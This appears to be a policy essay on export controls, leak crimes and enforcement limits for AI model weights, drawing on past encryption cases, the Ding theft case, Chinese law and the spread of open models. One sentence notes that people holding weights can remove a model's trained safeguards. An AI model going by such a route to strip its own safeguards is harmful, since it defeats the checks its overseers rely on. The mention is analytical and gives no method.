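Bernstein sued in 1995 on constitutional grounds. A constitutional claim was about the only way to get a licensing decision before a judge, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999). Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the munitions rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government had just moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules Patel struck down in 1997.

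In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. The government had argued that it was controlling what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority replied that source code remains protected even though it also has a function, and compared cryptographers' use of code to mathematicians' use of equations.

That opinion is famous, but it isn't binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to Patel.

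The case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* shows that Judge Patel ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, although Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. According to a release on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, Patel relied on the government's promises not to enforce several parts of the new rules and never decided whether those rules were constitutional.

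The blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) calls this a strategy of easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The same could easily happen with AI models, as the dropped lawsuit over the June order suggests.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won the more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. Officials decided that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code.

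In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger calls this the leading case on the subject. It binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the judges left the export rules in place, said that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider the amended rules. Because they did not extend the ruling to object code, it offers only indirect support to a developer who wants to publish weights.

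### What the controls delayed and what they cost

The amended rules of January 2000 let companies export most consumer encryption products with strong keys after a government review, and let programmers post open source code if they notified the government. Today BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as a common example of publicly available software that the rules don't cover.

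The controls delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad, although foreigners who really wanted it could get PGP or write their own. Many people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their browser, and most of them probably never thought about key lengths. This may have been quite useful to American intelligence agencies, because even a careful organisation has members who use ordinary software. How much the agencies learned is secret, so nobody outside the government can say whether the benefits of the delay outweighed the drawbacks.

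The encryption controls forced American companies to maintain two versions of their products and gave foreign customers who wanted strong encryption a reason to buy elsewhere. The controls also discouraged criticism. The Ninth Circuit quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which companies said they had good reason to hide their dissatisfaction, because they were at the mercy of the officials who issued licences. Some researchers also censored their own work. AI developers that needed a licence for every major release would have similar reasons to keep quiet.

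Another harm from the controls emerged in 2015, fifteen years after they were relaxed. Many web servers still supported the old export-grade encryption so that they could connect to outdated software. Researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this. An attacker who controlled part of the network could alter the opening messages of a connection to make the two computers use a weak 512-bit key, the kind once required for export. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Americans were also vulnerable, although the weak encryption had been meant for foreigners.

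### How far the comparison goes

The strongest reason to expect controls on weights to work better than controls on encryption did is that encryption was easy to reproduce. Mathematicians had published the methods, and a competent programmer in any country could turn them into a short program. A leading AI model, by contrast, takes scarce chips and an experienced team. A government that withholds the weights can keep foreigners from a model that most of them could not make, at least until another laboratory publishes a similar one.

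This advantage largely disappears once the weights are public, because anyone can copy them without repeating the training. Printing the weights in a book wouldn't work, though, because at 5,000 numbers to a page, a model with 2 trillion weights would fill 400 million pages. Fewer people could use an illegal copy, too, since a very large model won't run on a home computer the way PGP did.

The government would probably have a stronger security argument for blocking publication of a model than it had in *Bernstein*, where it did not claim that publishing the encryption code would directly and immediately endanger the country. A capable model can help its user attack someone else, while encryption mainly protects the people who use it. But blocking publication would also keep the model from people defending against such attacks.

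A government might try to limit this loss by allowing developers to publish a weaker version of a model, as it once allowed them to export weaker encryption. If the developer removed some of the model's ability to find software flaws, for example, a hospital abroad could still use it for other work. But the hospital might keep running that version for years, and American companies that exchange data with it could be exposed to flaws the weaker model had missed. With a hosted model, the developer can replace the weaker version for everyone at once.

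## Making leaks a crime and keeping staff and companies at home

Export licences control developers that are willing to ask before sharing a model. An engineer who copies the weights onto a private drive or an intruder who steals them over the internet won't apply for a licence, so governments deal with these people mainly through criminal law, which can punish them afterwards and may deter some.

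Several crimes in Chinese law already cover such leaks, and in 2026 Chinese officials discussed adding another. They also made it harder for AI companies and their staff to leave the country.

### The proposed leak offence

Participants in the Chinese commerce ministry's summer talks discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Only one source described the offence, and officials had not published any text for it.

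The commerce ministry could not create the offence alone, because in China only the national legislature can define new crimes. Legislators would have to decide what counts as a leak. An employee who sells weights to a foreign company is an easy case, but it is harder to say what should happen to an engineer who leaves a server unprotected by mistake or describes a training method in a job interview. The law would also have to say whether a company can leak its own technology, since no theft occurs when founders willingly give their weights to a foreign partner.

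If a leak were classed as a national security crime, a suspect in custody would also need the investigators' permission to see a lawyer, and the police could hold the suspect for months at a place of their choosing outside the normal detention system. Many engineers would probably find this more frightening than a longer maximum sentence.

### Chinese laws that already apply

Chinese prosecutors can already choose between several offences, depending on what someone leaked and who received it.

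| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | An AI case it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Infringing trade secrets (Criminal Law, Article 219) | The accused wrongfully took, disclosed or used a trade secret, in serious circumstances | An engineer takes unpublished weights to a rival in Shanghai |
| Supplying trade secrets to foreigners (Article 219-1) | The accused stole, bought or illegally provided a trade secret for a foreign organisation or person | The engineer sends the weights to a start-up in California |
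| Supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners (Article 111) | Similar acts, but involving a state secret or "intelligence" | A contractor sells a model built for the army |
| Espionage (Article 110) | The accused joined a foreign spy organisation or accepted a task from it | An employee copies weights on a foreign agency's instructions |
| Unlicensed technology export (several crimes, including smuggling) | The technology was on a control list and the exporter had no licence | A company installs a restricted model in Dubai without applying |

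Article 219-1 already covers much of what the officials discussed. Prosecutors don't have to connect the recipient to a foreign government, so the article applies even to selling weights to a private company abroad. A new offence would mainly criminalise leaks that stay inside China and aren't serious enough for Article 219, and perhaps careless leaks.

State secrets law is harder to apply to a commercial model because officials must first classify the information. "Intelligence" is a much looser category. The translation firm CBL explains that it includes anything that affects state security, which could plausibly cover the weights of a leading model even if nobody had classified them. The most serious cases under Articles 110 and 111 can lead to life imprisonment or death.

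China has also strengthened the ordinary protection of trade secrets. New rules from its market regulator took effect on 1 June 2026 and explicitly cover data, algorithms and code. They also apply beyond China's borders, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*. The regulator can fine violators up to 5 million yuan, or about €630,000, according to Newswav's *New trade secret rules*. In August the regulator publicised what it called the country's first trade-secret enforcement case over a large model built for a particular industry (MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026)). Under civil law, a company can also sue both an employee who steals its secrets and a rival who induces the employee to break a confidentiality agreement (Long, Liu and Jin, *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025)).

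Chinese criminal law applies to Chinese citizens wherever they are, so a Chinese engineer who leaks weights while working in Singapore can still face charges at home. The law also covers foreigners if any part of the crime, or its result, took place in China. When a foreigner acts entirely abroad, it covers only crimes against the Chinese state or its citizens that carry a minimum sentence of three years in prison, and only if the act is also a crime where it happened. China would still have to get custody of the person, which is difficult if they stay in a country that won't extradite them.

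### American law and the Ding case

The United States relies mainly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. The first, theft of trade secrets, carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the accused knowingly took a trade secret without permission, intended someone other than its owner to profit, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The second, economic espionage, carries up to 15 years. Prosecutors must show that the accused knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it substantially controls. That benefit can be strategic as well as financial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

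The weights of a closed model fit the definition of a trade secret well, since they are valuable partly because competitors don't have them. But they qualify only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. Letting every employee and contractor copy the weights might weaken a laboratory's case against a thief.

The maximum fine for an organisation is at least three times what the stolen secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided (U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*). A foreign developer that saved $500 million by taking a model could therefore face a fine of $1.5 billion, if an American court could enforce it.

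The best-known recent prosecution involved AI, but not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he copied internal information into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files described the chips, data centres and software that Google used to train large models.

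While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, saying he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

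In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

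Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not sponsor or coordinate the theft, Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors still had to show what Ding intended when he took the files. At a hearing before the acquittal, Chhabria doubted that Ding's dealings in September or October 2023 could show what he had intended by April of that year. Ding also downloaded the files to his own laptop that December, after those dealings, but the judge said prosecutors had not presented this to the jury as a theft.

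Someone who steals model weights could easily create the same problem by copying them first and looking for a buyer later. The statute also covers delivering a secret, so prosecutors could charge the later transfer instead if they had evidence of it. They can also charge an attempt, which carries the same maximum penalty. That is useful for weights because preventing the transfer matters far more than punishing it.

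On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term was far below the 10-year maximum for each count, which may reflect how amateurish the theft was, since the judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). By October Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

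#### Thieves and buyers abroad

The Economic Espionage Act applies abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone does something to further the crime inside the United States. It would therefore cover an American living in Paris who sold weights, and probably a hacker in Shanghai who broke into a server in Virginia. It would apparently not cover a foreigner who copied an American model from a customer's servers in Frankfurt if nobody did anything in the United States to further the theft. Even if the Act covered the hacker in Shanghai, he would be safe from arrest while he stayed in China, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

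Foreign state companies are difficult to prosecute even when the statute covers them. In 2012 the Justice Department charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, over stolen methods for making a white pigment. The parties spent years arguing about how to deliver a summons to a company with no American address and whether state ownership gave it immunity. The government won the immunity argument, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Prosecutors dropped the case within a week without explaining why. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* concludes that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

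Sanctions can avoid some of these difficulties because the government doesn't need to bring anyone to court. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups, and two of MiraclePlus's funds. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, China Money Network reports. The government first used the law behind these sanctions in February 2026, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The sanctions hurt a company that wants American money, but they would hardly affect a state laboratory that doesn't need any.

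### Start-ups, staff and investors

Theft laws don't stop a model's owner from leaving the country, so China has also used controls on companies, travel and investment.

In April, China's state planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore before the deal. Manus's main product was an AI agent that relied heavily on other companies' models, so the order probably protected the team and its methods more than any model weights. In 2026 Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, three people told Reuters. Moving abroad can involve an export if the company sends restricted source code to its new office, or if its engineers explain restricted methods to foreign colleagues.

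It is hard to investigate a company after it has moved, because its code and people are already abroad. New rules on outward investment, which the State Council published on 1 June and which took effect a month later, may help the government act earlier. They are China's first unified administrative rules on the subject, according to CBIL, a legal bulletin. Reuters describes them as tightening control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. A founder planning to put a Chinese AI business under a foreign parent company would have to consider them before signing anything.

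China has also restricted the movement of AI staff. Newswav cites a Bloomberg report of such limits, and by July The Straits Times reported that travel curbs had extended to top AI talent at private firms. Unlike the American deemed-export rule, a travel curb applies to a country's own engineers. It can stop an engineer from taking a job in California or spending a month at a foreign laboratory, but it does little to prevent a video call. It also keeps engineers from attending conferences where they would have learned from foreigners.

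Reports of possible limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups come from the same single source as those of the leak offence. Investors often get access to a company's plans and sometimes a seat on its board, and they may press it to move abroad or sell. A rule could let foreign investors put in money but bar them from technical information and board seats. A complete ban would be simpler to enforce but would hurt start-ups that can't raise enough at home. US Treasury rules have already restricted American investment in some Chinese AI developers since January 2025.

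### Whether harsher penalties would stop spies

Thirty years after Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act, American intelligence officials still describe theft as a huge problem. In November 2026 they warned that China was mobilising its government, private firms and citizens to steal AI and chip technology through hacking and honey traps, in which an agent seduces a target (The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026)). This is one side's warning about its main rival, and it can't show how much theft the law has prevented. Still, longer prison sentences seem unlikely to deter intelligence officers who never leave their own country.

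Penalties have more effect on insiders, who usually live in the country they are stealing from. An engineer with a good salary and a family has a lot to lose. A foreign intelligence service that needs a password or a copy of the training code may have to recruit an insider. Such services still use honey traps, which suggests that hacking isn't always enough. But harsh penalties can also help the recruiter. Once an employee has handed over something small, the recruiter can threaten to expose them, and the threat works better if the prison sentence is long.

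A developer's own security does much more than criminal law to stop hackers working from abroad. Letting only a few employees copy the weights, and requiring a second person to approve each copy, also works against insiders who don't expect to get caught. Ding copied files for about a year, which suggests that poor detection was a bigger problem than too low a maximum sentence.

Broad enforcement can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on China in June 2026, some witnesses argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). American laboratories employ many researchers of Chinese origin, and some will go elsewhere if investigators treat their nationality as evidence of guilt.

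### Employees who report dangers

A law against any leak could also punish an employee who reveals that a model is dangerous. For example, an engineer might find that a model can help a novice make a pathogen and that managers plan to release it anyway. To persuade a regulator, the engineer may have to hand over confidential test results. Whether a new Chinese law would make this a crime depends on details that officials had not made public in July, especially whether the law would require an intent to help a competitor or a foreign recipient.

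American trade-secret law is safer for an employee who warns a regulator about a model, because prosecutors must prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to profit from the secret. Someone giving a warning doesn't intend that, so the warning isn't theft. Federal law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity wouldn't clearly cover the employee if releasing the model was legal.

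California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop frontier models. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The activities don't have to be illegal. A company may not punish these employees for reporting or use a confidentiality agreement to stop them, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

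These protections are useful but narrow. A programmer who discovers the same danger while doing unrelated work may not count as a protected employee under SB 53. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist or a foreign government's AI testing institute, even if the danger is mainly to people abroad. And a state law can't stop federal prosecutors from enforcing export rules, so an engineer who sent controlled source code to testers in London could still be prosecuted.

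A government that wants to make leaks a crime could avoid most of this problem by exempting confidential reports to a regulator and requiring proof that the accused meant to help a competitor or foreign power. Neither change would protect someone who sells model weights. The regulator would also need some independence from the officials promoting the model, or employees would have little reason to trust it with a warning.

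### Talent that leaves early

Controls on people and companies mostly affect those who already have something valuable, so ambitious engineers and founders have a reason to leave before the controls apply to them. A student in Beijing who expects that joining a leading laboratory will make it hard to travel may take a job in Singapore instead, and one already studying abroad may not return. The country then loses the person's whole career, when without the controls it might have lost only the last part.

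It is uncertain how many people would leave. China's leading AI companies offer interesting work and good pay, many engineers want to stay near their families, and strict American immigration rules make leaving less attractive. The restrictions probably do more to drive away founders, who can choose where to incorporate before they have much technology to export. The Manus order shows that moving a company abroad after it succeeds may not protect a sale to an American buyer. Some founders will stay in China and give up on foreign buyers, as Beijing presumably hopes, but others will start their companies abroad.

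## What can be enforced once weights are public

Criminal law and travel curbs can only help before a model's weights become public. Once anyone can download the weights, whether through a leak or the developer's choice to publish, the government has to deal with people who already hold copies, many of whom live abroad and have broken no law.

In 2023, Meta learned how little a developer can do once its weights are public. That February it announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use, so it had a list of recipients much like the one an export licence would produce. A week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to download the files through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file passes pieces of it on to others.

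Other people built on LLaMA almost at once. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later researchers at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version they had trained for less than $600 to follow instructions. Meta got the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a program that fetched the leaked weights, but the weights were also shared over BitTorrent, which has no central server to switch off. In July Meta published LLaMA's successor for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

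### From the official page to a foreign server

A deliberate release spreads in much the same way, but faster. Suppose Beijing decided that it should not have let the start-up Moonshot AI publish Kimi K3. According to AKE Group's *China* (2026), Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and calls it the largest open-weight system yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

#### Downloads

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can download that in a little over six hours, so complete copies could have existed abroad on the day of release.

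Beijing could still order Moonshot to delete the model from its page on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish open weights. The order would bind Moonshot and stop new downloads from that page. Officials would still not know who already had the model, because people can download most public models on Hugging Face without an account.

There are far too many downloads to trace. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's had 418 million so far that year and Meta's 227 million. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

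These figures overstate how many people hold a copy, since automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Where the size is known, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads on the site and those above 100 billion for only 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. But if Alibaba's downloads followed the same pattern, 30 million of them would still be of models with more than 100 billion parameters.

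#### Mirror copies

Some people who download a model repost it on another website, a university server or BitTorrent. Beijing could order Chinese sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope, to remove these copies, but it has no authority over a university in Toronto. Moonshot could send takedown requests abroad, as Meta did, but open licences usually allow people to redistribute the model, so most of the copies would be legal.

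A mirrored copy of the weights can be as trustworthy as the original. Hosting sites commonly list a hash, or short fingerprint, for each file, so anyone can check whether a copy from a stranger has the same hash. A site that wanted to obey a removal order could also use the hashes to find and block exact copies.

#### Compressed versions

The fingerprint check fails once someone compresses the model, usually by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The file shrinks to about a quarter of its size and the model usually works nearly as well, but the fingerprint no longer matches. A hosting site would then have to search by name or compare the models themselves.

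An order to stop distributing compressed versions would bind the people who make them if they live in the country that issued it, but many don't. Unsloth, a community account that specialises in compressed and ready-to-train versions, has become the third-largest source of derived models on Hugging Face, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

#### Fine-tuned descendants

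Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, often on the user's own data. The same report counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate the total would have passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is consistent with the later count in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes other sites.

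Some of the people who build on these models are beyond Beijing's reach. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Qwen. American companies do the same. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted from Chinese ones.

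To restrict models derived from a public one, a government would first have to say how much of the original a model must contain to count as derived. People can also publish only their changes, as a separate file that users combine with the original weights. The Alpaca team did this because LLaMA's licence didn't let them distribute Meta's weights. A ban on copies of the original might not cover such a file.

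American law in principle reaches further than Chinese law, because it also covers re-exports. But its rules exclude published software, including openly released weights. A leaked American model might not count as published, since its owner never agreed to unrestricted distribution. The US government would then have a stronger legal claim over the copies, though they would be just as hard to find as copies of an openly released model.

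#### Foreign hosts

Finally, a company with servers in Frankfurt can run Kimi K3 and sell access to customers, who then need neither the weights nor the chips to run it. Chinese models have become common abroad. In mid-2026, 龙 reports, the six most popular models on OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models, all came from Chinese developers, though the developers' own servers handled some of those requests.

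Beijing could order Chinese companies to stop hosting the model, including on their servers abroad. It could pressure a German host only if the host also did business in China.

### Why nobody can recall the copies

Deleting the official copy mainly inconveniences people who don't have the model yet. Anyone who already has the weights can run the model on a server disconnected from the internet for as long as the hardware lasts, and the developer cannot switch it off.

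Changing the licence doesn't help much either. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Fable 5 and promoted it as a model without borders. The release was under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the work. Z.ai could put stricter terms on its next model, but those terms would not apply to the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already have. Even if a court allowed a developer to withdraw its permission, the developer would have to find and sue each user, and it might lose because whether copyright covers weights is unsettled.

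Licence terms that are strict from the start have a similar weakness. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Meta would probably have been unable to enforce that rule against an army.

A government can also prosecute whoever released the weights. That may well deter others, but it doesn't remove the copies already made, as the American investigation of PGP's author showed. China's draft reflects this limit by exempting weights that are already public.

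A government also cannot rely on the safeguards a developer trained into the model, because users who hold the weights can bypass or remove them (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

### How much hardware a large model needs

Having the file is not enough to use it. To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer normally has to hold all the weights in fast memory. For a model with 1 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each:

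memory for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8
= 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8
= 5 × 10^11 bytes, or 500 GB

The model also needs working memory for each conversation, so 500 GB is a minimum.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion (Qwen3.8-27B) | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | One good gaming graphics card |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
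| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The best graphics cards for home computers have about 32 GB of memory, so a hobbyist would need 16 of them to run the trillion-parameter model. They could use cheaper, slower memory instead. The speed is tolerable for models that use only part of their weights at a time, but long tasks would still be very slow.

A server with eight advanced chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars to buy, or tens of dollars an hour to rent. That is an ordinary expense for a company or government agency, and a well-funded criminal group could afford it too. Memory requirements therefore keep casual users from running the largest models, but do little to stop the armies and intelligence services that governments say they worry about most.

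Even this limit does not apply to small models. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published in August 2026, gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it runs on computers that many people already own.

#### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, American export controls let Chinese companies rent computing hardware that they couldn't buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat remote computing as an export, so a data centre in a third country could let a Chinese company use chips that could not be shipped to China without a licence.

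A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

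An Nvidia H100, a chip that many data centres use, has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 servers of eight chips, each able to hold a copy of the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The limit seems to apply to all the Chinese customers of one data centre together, or of several that work as a single network, but they would still have plenty of chips to run published models. The rule does much more to prevent them from training a leading model or serving one to millions of people.

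Companies elsewhere can rent as much as before. A bank in Paris needs no licence to run Kimi K3 or an American open model on rented chips. But some foreign companies will find it harder to buy hardware, because the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already exceed the threshold for Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

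BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing chip controls. It applies whichever model a company uses. While tightening control of hardware, the rule also formally abolished 4E091, the American export category for the weights of advanced closed models, which was Washington's only general control on weights.

### Where export controls still work

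Seven weeks before that rule appeared, Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where a few companies supply something many users need. The idea is sensible, since a government can't pursue millions of people who have copies but can send a letter to a handful of companies.

Experts disagree about which chokepoints matter. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, thinks the debate overstates the long-term importance of restricting chips. It would pay more attention to cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring tools, where people use AI. An article in Just Security questions whether the old assumptions about chokepoints are still a good guide to policy.

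The answer also depends on which government is asking, because the companies that distribute and run models are mostly American.

| Point of control | What Washington could try to order | What Beijing could try to order |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face and GitHub to remove a model | Chinese sites to remove it, and Chinese developers to delete their pages abroad |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop serving certain customers | Alibaba and other Chinese companies to do the same |
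| Advanced chips | Suppliers in many countries to refuse a sale | Chinese suppliers to refuse a sale |
| Foreign companies that use the model | Those with assets or sales in the United States to stop | Those with assets or sales in China to stop |
| Technical support | American companies to stop helping foreign users | Chinese companies to stop helping foreign users |
| The next version | The developer not to publish it, if the courts agreed | The developer not to publish it |

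#### Hosting sites and clouds

On Hugging Face, 1.5 per cent of the models account for 99.2 per cent of the downloads, 华尔街见闻 reports. The site had 2.96 million public models in the summer of 2026, so 1.5 per cent is about 44,000. If the US government got Hugging Face to remove a popular American model and the best-known models derived from it, most people who wanted it would no longer find it easily, though the most determined would look for a mirror.

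A milder order could let the site keep hosting the model but require it to check who downloads it. According to another article in Just Security, checks on each customer would destroy the core of open access. They would also come too late for copies already downloaded. For American models, either order would face the exclusion for published software and probably a free-speech challenge.

Cloud companies are a better place to apply controls, because their customers need them every day. A cloud company that sells access to a particular model can end that access at any time, and a customer without its own chips then loses the model. But many customers rent chips and load whatever weights they like. The cloud company may not know which model they are running, and it would have to inspect their private work to find out. A rule about customers, such as the November 2026 rule, is therefore much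 easier to follow than a rule about models.

#### Chips

Chips are scarce and expensive, and buyers need more of them as they use AI more. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment China once sold to developing countries. The weights are almost free, but they are useless without other components that cost far more, so a country can become dependent on whoever supplies those components. The article quotes a description of Chinese open models in Malaysia as "something you can control", but a country has much less control over the servers than over the model file.

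This supports Khawam's argument, but mostly for the United States. Beijing could not use Nvidia's chips to keep foreigners from running Kimi K3, and Washington has no reason to do it on Beijing's behalf. Even Washington cannot target American models alone by withholding chips, because a chip that can run a published American model can run a Chinese one too. Refusing to sell it denies the buyer AI in general, but has no effect on chips the buyer already owns.

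#### Companies with something to lose

A government can also punish foreign companies for using a model, even if it can't control access to the model itself. A German carmaker that sells hundreds of thousands of cars in China would probably obey if Beijing told it to stop using a Chinese model. Washington could threaten a foreign bank with the loss of its American business. Both governments already keep lists of foreign companies they restrict, so they would not need a new system for this.

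Restrictions on a model with public weights would be harder to enforce than to threaten. A bank can use the model internally without anyone outside knowing, and a model derived from it and renamed may be difficult to recognise. But companies with large foreign businesses have lawyers and auditors who would insist that they comply. The controls would therefore mostly affect careful users, and armies and criminal gangs would keep using the model.

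Cutting off technical support is an even weaker measure. A company that has built its products on Qwen may pay Alibaba for advice, custom training or help with faults, and Beijing could forbid Alibaba to provide them. That could be a serious problem for a hospital with a small computing department. But much of the software that runs open models is also open and has maintainers in many countries. So many people adapt Qwen that foreign consultants can do most of the same work.

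#### The next version

A government has by far the most power over weights before the developer publishes them, because it can deal with one company in its own country before any copies exist abroad. Developers often withhold weights even without a government restriction. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had published weights, though not always those of their most advanced models.

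If the next version is held back, foreign users still have the weights that were already published. The city government of Rio could keep running its model and training it further. But the model would slowly fall behind, and Alibaba would not publish a better base for it. How much that matters depends on how soon another developer publishes an equally good one.

To use this power well, officials need to know about a model before its release. The filing requirement in China's draft would give Chinese officials that notice. American officials may get less notice, because their voluntary review reportedly exempts open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reports that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

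Officials would also have to decide with less evidence, because nobody has yet misused a model that is still on the developer's servers. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on regulating AI, accepts that irreversibility is the strongest reason to block an open release, but supports blocking one only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard is reasonable for a single dangerous model, but it would not justify stopping open releases in general to protect a technical lead.

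A general stop to open releases in China would hurt Chinese developers and the American companies that adapt their models. The United States had few large open models in the first seven months of 2026. The biggest were Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion. Companies that now start from Kimi or Qwen could switch to one of these, stay with the last Chinese version they had downloaded, or pay to train a large model themselves.

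## How long a restriction keeps foreigners behind

Restricting access to a model keeps foreigners behind only until another laboratory offers them one as good. This delay is the substitution lag. If the lag is short, the restriction can drive customers away and achieve very little.

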